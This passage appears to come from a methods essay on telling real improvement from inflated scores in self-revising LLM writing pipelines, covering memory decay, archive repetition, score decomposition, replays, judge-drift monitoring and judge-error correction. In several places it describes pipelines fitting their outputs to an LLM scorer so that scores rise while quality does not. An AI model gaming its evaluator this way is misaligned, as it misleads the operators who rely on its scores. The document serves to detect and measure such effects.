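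A single rewrite can erase most of an accumulated memory and lower accuracy. In a case from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up a memory of 18,282 tokens on AppWorld and had 66.7% accuracy. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory.

Giving a stronger agent control of its own memory does not reliably solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four recent models inspect, revise and delete their notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Each peak is the highest of several measurements, so the drop from it overstates the decline. Comparing final scores with the scores without memory avoids this bias. By that comparison,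 Sonnet 5 ended 8 percentage points higher, GLM 5.2 was unchanged, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each 10 points lower.

Agents can also get worse at new tasks. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a sequence of 450 programming tasks and regularly tested it on 50 unseen ones. Two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, helped at first, but both eventually did worse than no memory. After 400 tasks, a third system, Hippo, solved 82% of the unseen tasks, 22 percentage points more than the better of the other two. It had kept 83 entries, compared with 270 and 665. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also found that success didn't rise steadily with the size of the memory, and that storing entries selectively could match the best result from storing everything while keeping far fewer entries.

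A comparison of early and late averages can miss this pattern. If true quality goes from 70 in the early phase to 78 in the middle and 73 in the late phase, the late phase is still better than the early one, although the memory has started to lower quality. In these experiments a program could check most of the results, but a content pipeline often gets both its score and its lessons from the same scorer, so score fitting could keep the score from falling when quality does.

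### Whether length itself is the problem

A long prompt might reduce a model's performance even if every instruction in it is sound. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss among 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model showed no loss.

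Length doesn't explain every decline, though. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so they attribute the much larger drop in their puzzle experiments to the content of the lessons. A content operator can run a similar test by padding an early prompt with irrelevant text to the length of the late one. If the articles stay as good, length alone probably isn't the problem.

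Longer contexts can also reduce the need for memory. In *EvoMemBench* (2026), the best memory method raised success by 14.5 points when the agent could use 16,000 tokens of context, but by only 8.5 points when it could use 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, several other methods did worse than no memory. The agent could see more of its original history, so a summary added less.

### Repetition across the archive

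Pipelines can also store whole pieces as examples. EvoBlog does this within a single job. When a pipeline does it across jobs, later articles can start to resemble one another, and scoring each article separately won't detect the similarity.

Suppose a website publishes four articles on computer security for small firms. The one about backups opens with a bakery that loses its order book, and scores 84. The other three score 76, so the average is 78. The pipeline saves the backup article as an example, and each of the next four articles opens with a small shop that loses something important. All four score 84. The average has risen by 6 points, and a reader may well prefer any one of the new articles to the old ones, but all four tell nearly the same story.

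The scorer can't detect the repetition because it sees one article at a time. The archive's average is

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

where *s* is the score of a single piece. Nothing in the formula depends on how the pieces relate to each other, so an archive made up of copies of its best article would have the highest average of all. Detecting repetition requires comparing articles with each other, as the stage that catches duplicated ideas at Fountain City presumably does.

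An LLM pipeline can fall into repetition even if its model is never retrained. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased the result. They soon settled into short repeating cycles instead of producing ever more varied wordings. Changing the model, the prompt or the temperature didn't stop this. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of repeated processing from model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on AI-generated text.

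However, the paraphrasing experiment repeatedly reworks the same text, while a content pipeline gets a new brief for each article. New topics should weaken the tendency to repeat, but the experiment can't show by how much.

One of Stroganov's runs shows something similar in a less restricted task. When asked to make itself happier, Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of identities. Over 20 versions it was a gardener or cultivator four times and a weaver three times. New versions criticised the identity they replaced, so the record reads like steady progress even though Gemini kept returning to earlier ideas.

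In the puzzle experiments, keeping full records of past work worked better than keeping condensed lessons, but that approach may not suit a content pipeline. Reusing a method from an earlier puzzle does no harm if it solves the next one. But when a pipeline reuses the structure and stories of earlier articles, each new article can be better while the archive becomes more repetitive, and the average score would reflect only the improvement.

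## Splitting an observed rise into its causes

A pipeline can get a new scorer, add a gate, move to easier topics and rewrite its own prompts in the same month. The log then shows a single rise with several possible causes. An operator can find out how much each cause contributed by measuring its effect separately and checking that the effects add up to the total rise.

### Accounting for a 12-point rise

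Suppose the average score of a pipeline's published pieces rises from 66 in the early phase to 78 in the late phase. In the early phase the pipeline published every first draft, and 40% were tutorials and 60% news items. By the late phase the provider had updated the scoring model, the pipeline had added a gate, and 70% of first drafts were tutorials. The rise has four parts:

12 = 3 (scorer) + 4 (gate) + 3 (topic mix) + 2 (gain on the same topics)

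To measure how much of the rise comes from the scorer, the operator has its old and new versions score the same anchor set. If the new version adds 3 points to every anchor, the late average is 75 on the old scale. A single correction works only if the shift is similar for weak and strong pieces, and it may not be. When Sunkavalli compared LLM marks with human marks on four sets of English essays, the models were relatively harsher on strong essays in two sets and relatively kinder to them in another. The anchors should also resemble the pipeline's own pieces, because constructed anchors can overstate a shift, as Zhang and Yang found with Gemma.

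Next, the operator compares the published pieces with all the late-phase first drafts, including those the gate rejected. The first drafts average 71 on the old scale, so the gate adds 4 points. Part of this gain is the winner's curse. With a reliability of 0.6, the published pieces would lead the average draft by only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points if they were scored again, so the other 1.6 points were luck.

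Early tutorials averaged 72 and early news items 62. On the same scale, late first drafts averaged 74 for tutorials and 64 for news items. With the early mix of topics, the late drafts would average 0.4 × 74 + 0.6 × 64 = 68 instead of 71, so the extra tutorials add 3 points. That leaves a gain of 2 points on the same topics, from 66 to 68.

A held-out scorer, calibrated to the same scale, then scores early and late drafts on those topics, and the late drafts score only 1 point higher. The other point may be due to score fitting, or the held-out scorer may have missed a real improvement.

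| Part of the rise | Points | Evidence of better published pieces | Evidence of better drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More generous scorer | 3.0 | No | No |
| Lucky scores at the gate | 1.6 | No | No |
| Drafts that score higher consistently | 2.4 | Some | No |
| More tutorials | 3.0 | No | No |
| Gain on the in-loop scorer only | 1.0 | Weak | Weak |
| Gain on both scorers | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

Only 1 of the 12 points is reasonably good evidence that the drafts improved.

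The small parts are also the least certain. Suppose the operator has 100 first drafts from each phase, and scores within a topic have an SD of 6. The 2-point gain then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Correcting for the new scorer with 60 anchors raises this to about 1.3 if the anchors' shifts have an SD of 7.5 points, which is within the range Sunkavalli found for model upgrades. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −0.6 to 4.6, so the drafts may not have improved at all. If the new scorer can score the early drafts directly, the operator avoids the anchor correction and its error.

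### When the parts overlap

In the example, tutorials and news items both gained 2 points. The calculation is less simple if only one of them improves. Suppose tutorials gain 5 points and news items gain none, while the share of tutorials still rises from 40% to 70%. The average first-draft score then rises by 6.5 points, from 66 to 72.5.

Let *p* be a topic's share of the drafts and *y* its average score, with E for early and L for late. Summed over all topics, the rise is exactly

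Σ pᴱ(yᴸ − yᴱ) + Σ (pᴸ − pᴱ)yᴱ + Σ (pᴸ − pᴱ)(yᴸ − yᴱ)

These terms are the gain with the early mix (2 points), the effect of the change in mix at the early scores (3 points) and an interaction (1.5 points). The interaction arises because the pipeline wrote more of the pieces that had improved. It is zero with the original figures because both topics gained the same amount.

An operator who first removes the mix effect, by applying the early mix to the late scores, attributes 4.5 points to the mix and 2 to better drafts. An operator who first removes the gain from better drafts, by applying the early scores to the late mix, attributes 3 points to the mix and 3.5 to better drafts. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the 1.5-point interaction between the two causes is included in whichever one the operator removes first.

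The interaction between two causes can be as large as their separate effects. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workspaces, measured two additions to an agent, called "skills" and "meta", separately and together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills alone raised task success by 47 percentage points and meta alone by 54. The interaction was −51, so the two together added only 50. Skills therefore contributed 47 points if added first and −4 if added second. Either addition alone lifted success from near zero to about 55–60%, leaving little for the other to improve. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the separate effects were 22 and 26 points, and the interaction of −9 was not statistically significant.

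The Shapley value averages over all possible orders to give one number per cause. It would assign 21.5 points to skills and 28.5 to meta. These add up to 50, but they don't show that either cause alone would have produced nearly all of the rise, so reporting the interaction separately is more informative.

A gate can also change the published topic mix, because it usually passes more drafts on easy topics. To avoid counting this effect twice, the 12-point example calculates the mix from first drafts and attributes any further change in the published mix to the gate.

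### What the log must contain

None of this is possible if the pipeline kept only published pieces and their scores. The log should contain:

- every draft, including rejected and deleted ones, with its brief, topic and attempt number
- the scorer's full response to each draft, along with its prompt, rubric, settings and exact model version
- the writing model's exact version and settings
- dated copies of the prompts, examples and memory
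- the number of calls, tokens and dollars spent on each piece
- the date of every known change and every human intervention

The scorer's full response matters because the program that extracts the score can also change. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that structured debate between LLM judges could change their decisions substantially. They argue that nobody can attribute such changes to the debate without a record of how the program parsed the answers and how it handled those it couldn't parse.

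*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends labelling each scored interaction with the version of the policy and evidence in use at the time. For a content pipeline, that would include the store of facts the scorer consults. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a disclosure card for the harness, the software that builds a model's prompts, runs its tools and controls retries. The card covers memory, budgets, retry rules and the points at which a person must approve something. An operator who claims that a pipeline ran without human feedback needs a record of those points.

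Providers don't announce every model change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that hosted models assigned to possible next tokens. It detected three changes to Hermes 4 405B on the hosting service Nebius between August and October 2025, and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December. On another service, the tokens once changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. A detected change is therefore a reason to rescore some anchors, but it doesn't prove that quality changed.

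Some services don't provide these probabilities. Sunkavalli instead had every model score the same 12 essays, called "canaries", at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. The canaries were meant to reveal unannounced changes in the models' behaviour, but the change they caught was the withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4.

### Replaying the early and late versions

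The point that both scorers confirmed could come from the pipeline's own changes or from a new writing model. A replay can separate them by running early and late versions on the same new briefs. It needs four combinations, because either the prompts and memory or the model can be early or late. The held-out scores might look like this:

| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Early prompts and memory | 66 | 69 |
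| Late prompts and memory | 68 | 67 |

The pipeline's score rose by 1 point, from 66 with the early model and no stored lessons to 67 with the late model and stored lessons. The lessons had larger effects than this small gain suggests. They raised the early model's score by 2 points, to 68, so the pipeline had improved itself. But they lowered the late model's score by 2 points, from 69 to 67, and the operator would now do better to delete them. The interaction between model and lessons is 67 − 68 − 69 + 66 = −4 points.

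Such reversals are plausible. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested structured prompts on 218 programming problems. GPT-4o gained less from these prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and some of the prompts made it perform worse. But the newer of two Qwen models still benefited substantially. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data. Newer models and revised prompts both raised scores, while changing the harness had no significant effect with Claude Opus but made GPT perform worse.

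Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard two models and two harnesses as the smallest valid design for separating the model's effect from the harness's. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points with the simplest harness and lost by 2 with the fullest. Changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The harness effect is therefore much better established than the reversals. The tasks were long programming jobs, where tools and retries probably matter more than in writing a short article.

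The briefs in a replay must be new to every version. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reserves a set of tasks before an agent starts learning and tests successive versions on it. The agent attempts each task once, with its memory frozen and all updates switched off, and nothing from the test feeds into later learning. A content operator can follow the same procedure, and should also give every version the same research notes. Otherwise the late version might score higher because the web had better information when its notes were gathered.

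Testing intermediate versions can reveal instability. *SEAGym* (2026) replayed successive versions of an agent that rewrites its own harness. The initial version solved 34 of 80 tasks and the final one 43, but a version in between solved only 6. The final version fixed 13 of the initial version's failures and lost 4 of its successes. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The agent had trained on these tasks, so the replay shows what it retained, not how well it handles new ones.

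An equal budget means the same total spending per finished article, including calls that plan, summarise or retrieve memory. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, counts such calls towards the limit. If the late version costs more, the operator can spend the difference on extra drafts from the early one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) similarly gives harness rewriting, independent attempts and repeated revision the same budget. The results with eight attempts per task in *Hippo* suggest that an apparent gain from rewriting may come only from extra search on the test tasks.

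The operator should remove version names, dates, attempt numbers and old scores so that the scorer can't tell which version wrote an article. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges that saw either a label calling the answer a revision or that label with an attempt number and an invented earlier score, and concluded that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. Scoring the articles from all four combinations in random order also helps, because any change in the scorer partway through then affects each combination about equally.

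Detecting small gains requires many briefs. If the difference between two versions' scores on the same brief has an SD of 8 points, an operator would need about 125 briefs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 500 for a 1-point gain. The interaction compares two such differences, so estimating it with the same precision requires about twice as many briefs.

Results for individual briefs are much noisier than the average. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a test from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which is a change divided by its standard error. A change counts as reliable if the index exceeds 1.96. If scores have an SD of 8 and a reliability of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between two single scores is 8 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 7.2, so an article's score would have to rise by about 14 points to count as a reliable change. *Beyond the Mean* therefore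 uses repeated generations for each item, and a content operator could have each version write several articles per brief.

### When the early model is gone

If the provider has already withdrawn the early model, the operator can still compare the early and late prompts on the current model. In the example, the score would fall from 69 to 67. This comparison shows whether the stored material helps now, but not whether it helped when the pipeline wrote it.

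If the early drafts are still in the log, the late pipeline can write new articles from the same briefs, and one scorer can score both sets together. This comparison measures the combined effect of the new prompts and the new model. Before the run, the operator has to clear the late pipeline's memory of any original articles and any lessons drawn from them.

Another option is to run both sets of prompts and memory on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) uses two such models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to test whether memory written for one model still works with another. The histories in its tests contain random codes, so the answers can't come from training, and a program checks the codes for exact matches, without an LLM judge. A substitute model may respond differently to a pipeline's prompts than the model it replaces,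 so its results are only a rough guide to past performance.

A replay is best done before the old model is retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) tested a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku on Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly improved on the original prompt. With automatically optimised prompts, the model made fewer errors on the main test, partly because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy fell on a second test. The old prompt worked well on the new model, unlike some of the structured prompts on GPT-4o, so operators need to test their own.

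### Monitoring the scorer while the pipeline runs

A replay looks back over a completed run. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor that runs alongside a system and, when scores fall, decides whether the system or its LLM judge has changed. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside 200 anchors with human scores. The original judge scores them all, and its average gap from the human scores becomes the baseline.
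2. After every fifth new piece, the current judge scores one anchor chosen at random.
3. The monitor bets that the gap has moved away from the baseline. It starts with a wealth of 1, which grows when the bets succeed and shrinks when they fail.
4. Other bets track whether the quality of new pieces has fallen. A cheap judge scores every piece, and the main judge scores a sample to correct the cheap one's errors.
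5. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the quality alarm within a fixed number of pieces called the guard window. If only the quality alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the verdict is "system".

For a bet that the judge has become more generous, each anchor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

Here *g* is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the baseline. The bet size, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. A matching bet that the judge has become harsher uses g₀ − g. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* equals g₀ on average and the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100. A wealth of 100 is therefore strong evidence of a change, no matter how often the operator looks.

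The monitor runs ten bets on the anchors, one for each direction of each of the five scoring criteria. Setting each bet's alarm threshold at 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. If every gap exceeded the baseline by 0.05 and λ were 1, each anchor would multiply the wealth by 1.05, and the alarm would sound after 95 anchors. Real gaps vary, so the monitor adjusts λ using the gaps observed so far.

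The anchors can be used to identify changes in the judge because the system cannot affect them. This does not strictly require human scores, because any shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores is the same as the shift in the judge's average score on the anchors. Human scores do help the operator decide whether the old or the new judge is closer to human opinion.

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 scored responses, with a change after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. Each run used a different random stream but the same version change. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one anchor scored every 20 pieces, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

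The monitor never attributed this version change to the system, but the new judge generally gave higher scores, and the quality bets detect only falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores as a real decline would. The monitor attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 pieces, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, it attributed the change correctly in all 120 runs with the longer window. In half of these runs the system had also become worse. Li's rule is designed to give the verdict "judge" in such cases, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm unreliable, so a "judge" verdict doesn't show that the writing stayed the same.

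An operator investigating a rising average would have to reverse the quality bets so that they test for improvement, and Li did not evaluate that version. The operator would also still need the accounting, because the verdict doesn't show how many points each cause contributed.

Detection can also be slow. In the runs with the more generous judge, the median alarm came 498 pieces after the change. A pipeline that publishes three articles a day would take more than five months to produce that many. But those 498 pieces correspond to only about 100 anchor scorings, which an operator could run in an afternoon. For a single comparison between two known versions, Sunkavalli's simpler check may be enough. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays.

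Repeating such a simple test every week would cause many false alarms. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Li ran a common monitoring method, a z-test on the most recent anchors after every new anchor score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the z-test raised an alarm before the change happened. An operator who checks a dashboard every Monday and announces an improvement at the first significant rise makes the same mistake. The operator can avoid it by fixing the comparison date in advance or by dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests.

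Anchors also need occasional replacement as topics and standards change, and new human scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Correcting each model's trend with votes on other unchanged models cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. An operator who commissions new human scores should therefore mix in some old anchors to reveal any change in the raters' standards.

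### Before-and-after regression

If an operator has a log with change dates but no anchors, a before-and-after regression can make some use of it. The method, also known as interrupted time series analysis, fits the scores to

score = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃P + error

*T* is the number of days since the log began. *D* is 0 before a known change and 1 after it, and *P* counts the days since the change. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) fitted this model to 175 features of news headlines, once for each product's release. At the 5% level, 350 regressions would produce about 17 significant results for any one coefficient by chance.

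Suppose scores rise by 0.05 points a day throughout a 120-day log, and a new scorer adds 3 points from day 60. Scores then average 6 points higher in the second half than in the first. The regression would estimate a 3-point jump and an unchanged daily trend. A new gate also tends to cause a jump, while accumulating prompts are more likely to change the slope.

A jump is sometimes part of a longer trend. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested for a change in scientific writing in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and repeated the analysis with false dates from earlier years. The false dates often produced changes in the same direction. The estimated change in em dash use in AI papers was 1.18 at the false date of January 2021 and 2.35 at the real date. The real date had the largest effect in 19 of 20 comparisons, so something probably changed around then,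 but some of the drift had begun earlier. A pipeline operator can run the same check by repeating the analysis as if the scorer had changed a month earlier than it did.

Regression can't separate changes that happened on the same day. If a pipeline uses one hosted model as both writer and scorer, an upgrade changes both, and the jump includes better writing and more generous scoring. *Toward AI epidemiology* includes each judge's identity in its regression to allow for differences in strictness. This helps when several judges score drafts in the same period. But if one scorer replaced another overnight, the term for the new scorer is identical to *D* and adds no information. Scoring old drafts with the upgraded model would show how much of the jump came from the scorer, and a replay would show whether the rest came from the writing model.

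## Evidence from outside the loop

A replay shows whether the late version of a pipeline outscores the early one on new briefs, but the score usually still comes from a language model. Better evidence comes from sources the pipeline never learned from. Testing it on tasks that never supplied feedback shows whether its lessons apply beyond the tasks that did. Finding out whether the pieces are also better requires a held-out scorer, facts that a program can check, or human readers.

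### Gains that shrink on new tasks

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati had language models write and revise their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Each game in the benchmark is an unfamiliar grid world whose rules and goal the player has to discover by experimenting. Players score up to 100 for completing levels, and less if they use more moves than people needed.

Each model built a harness from a minimal set of files and played five development games through it. It then revised the harness twice, with no human edits, each time after receiving its code, scores, costs and records of play. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, run three times each, produced 27 lineages, or series of versions. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games that were never used for feedback.

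Before any revision, the average scores were similar, at 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out ones. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80 (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). A log of the development games would therefore have shown three times the held-out gain. The true held-out gain may be zero, or it may be large enough to matter, because a study of 27 lineages can reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points.

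Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the adaptation gap:

G = (D_late − D_early) − (T_late − T_early)

Here *D* is the average score on the development tasks and *T* is the average score on the held-out tasks. The gap was 5.62 points, with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77. The evidence that development scores overstated the gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that held-out scores improved at all.

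An operator watching only the revision process would have seen no warning signs. In all 54 revisions, the model examined evidence from individual games and changed something that the evidence pointed to, and the new version passed its operating checks. Yet held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. Many of these score changes were probably noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points. But when the researchers retested one lineage with a large gain and one with a large loss, both the gain and the loss persisted.

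The models could have kept an old version but never did. If the researchers had kept whichever version scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68, and only five lineages would have declined. So development scores exaggerated progress but still helped identify the better versions. However, the researchers devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, and its advantage over always using the last version is uncertain, so it needs testing on new games.

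### A decline and a successful transfer

Lehmann and Vahdati contrast *SEAGym* with another earlier study. In the *SEAGym* run they cite, an agent completed 39 of 40 updates to its harness, but its successes on 55 held-out tasks fell from 21 (38.2%) to 13 (23.6%). They cite the run accurately, but successes on a separate set of 35 validation tasks also fell, from 13 to 8. An operator monitoring those tasks would have noticed the decline.

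That run was also one of four that differed in how many tasks the agent was given before each update. With 10 tasks per update, the success rate fell by 14.5 percentage points. With 20 it rose by 9.1, with 40 it rose by 1.8, and with 80 it fell by 16.4. Faults in the code that runs the agent contributed to both declines. A pipeline that edits only its prompts and memory can't introduce such faults.

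Another result from *SEAGym* looks more like an adaptation gap. TF-GRPO, which learns by comparing groups of attempts, gained 17.1 points on the validation tasks and 3.6 on the held-out ones, but lost 2.5 on tasks from other subjects. The researchers had picked the version with the best validation score, so the winner's curse may account for part of the 17.1-point gain. The changes also amount to only six, two and two tasks respectively.

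*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which gains did transfer. Claude Opus 4.8 revised a harness for legal work using feedback from 120 tasks. The researchers then ran the harness unchanged on 40 similar tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. They compared an ordinary search for better harnesses with one that limited which changes the model could make and keep.

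| Harness | Tasks that supplied feedback | Similar new tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Revised without restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Revised with restraints | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

An operator who looked only at the tasks that supplied feedback would have chosen the unrestrained version. On the other benchmarks, that version barely improved on the initial one, while the restrained version gained 3.9 points.

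The restraints let the model combine several edits early in the search but fewer later on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. In a content pipeline, it might reject a note saying that articles on backups should open with a bakery. Repeated runs of the initial harness show how much scores vary by chance, and a new version can't replace the current one if it scores below the best so far by more than that amount. Any increase in cost must bring a matching gain, and parts that stop helping become candidates for deletion.

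The adaptation gap for the restrained harness would be 1.1 − 3.9 = −2.8 points, but this number means little because the legal tasks started at 89.4, with little room to improve, while the other benchmarks started at 39.7. The formula works for the ARC-AGI-3 games because both sets used the same scale and started at similar scores.

The restrained harness used 55% more tokens than the initial one, so the transfer doesn't prove self-improvement at an equal budget. LLM judges also scored the legal tasks and two of the three other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues answer that their method also produced gains in engineering design, where simulations grade the results. This is good evidence that the method can produce real gains, but the engineering harness came from a separate search, so its success can't rule out that the legal harness was partly fitted to the judges' preferences.

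### From games to articles

The sizes of these gains won't carry over to a content pipeline. Briefs for one website resemble each other more than games with different rules do, so lessons may transfer better. In the legal work, even the unrestrained harness gained 2.0 points on similar new tasks, compared with 3.4 on the tasks that supplied feedback. On the other hand, a fixed rule scores the games, so a harness can't gain points by appealing to a scorer's preferences. A content pipeline can overfit to those preferences, in addition to overfitting to its topics as the harnesses did to the development games.

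A test on new briefs may not reveal score fitting, because saved lessons tailored to the scorer raise scores on those briefs too. The adaptation gap would then be zero even though readers had gained nothing.

The procedure carries over, since the briefs reserved for a replay can serve as held-out tasks, but they become a less reliable test with reuse. An operator who sees a poor result, changes the pipeline and tests again on the same briefs is using them as feedback, even if the pipeline never receives a score.

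### Facts that a program can check

A program can check whether links work, whether a quotation appears in its source, whether code runs and whether the figures in a table add up. The style of the prose doesn't affect the results. But these checks cover only a small part of what makes an article good, and an article can pass them all and still mislead readers.

*AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises social media posts for online sellers. All 864 posts passed automatic checks for format and banned expressions, and all but one passed a check on title length. People reviewed 240 of the posts and judged that 63 (26%) had at least one factual problem or broke a constraint, but the study's LLM judge gave the revised posts an average of 5 out of 5 for preserving facts. The human sample also included first drafts, so the 26% isn't directly comparable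 with the judge's score, but the automatic checks clearly missed many problems.

A check also becomes less useful once the pipeline has access to its results, because the writing model can pass it by deleting claims. An operator should therefore keep some checks out of the loop and count both the claims in each article and how many of them are right.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can judge qualities that no program can check, but they can't read everything. One solution is to have them label a sample, then estimate from those labels how often the scorer is wrong.

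Suppose that people would call each piece either good or bad, and the scorer passes or fails it. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good pieces that the scorer passes. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad pieces that it fails. If the true share of good pieces is θ, the pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose 50 of every 100 pieces are good in both phases and sensitivity stays at 0.9, so 45 good pieces pass in each phase. In the early phase specificity is 0.7, so 15 bad pieces also pass and the pass rate is 60%. By the late phase specificity has fallen to 0.3, so 35 bad pieces pass and the pass rate is 80%. The logged pass rate rises by 20 percentage points even though the share of good pieces hasn't changed.

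Specificity can fall even if the scorer doesn't change, because the pipeline may have learned to write bad pieces that the scorer rates highly. Rescoring the anchor texts wouldn't reveal the problem, since the scorer would give those older texts the same scores as before.

Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this estimator, which dates from work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It gives 0.3/0.6 for the early phase and 0.1/0.2 for the late one, both 50%. But if the operator reuses the early error rates in the late phase, the late estimate becomes 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and the correction increases the false rise from 20 points to 33.

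*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction because it still works when the share of good pieces changes. However, the correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and score fitting changes them. The operator therefore needs new human labels in each phase.

Researchers often use error rates estimated on other data instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. These included comparisons between two human reviewers, a type absent from the labelled pairs. The paper calls the assumption that the same error rates apply there plausible but untested.

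*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts on two models with the same error rates can make the comparison less accurate. The paper compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was right more often, by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. An operator who compares early and late versions of a pipeline could face the same problems.

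The interval is so wide because the correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3, J was only 0.09. In the pipeline example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so a 1-point error in the late pass rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimate.

With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to study whether items recommended by LLMs matched a catalogue. The researchers had only three labelled examples of items outside one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

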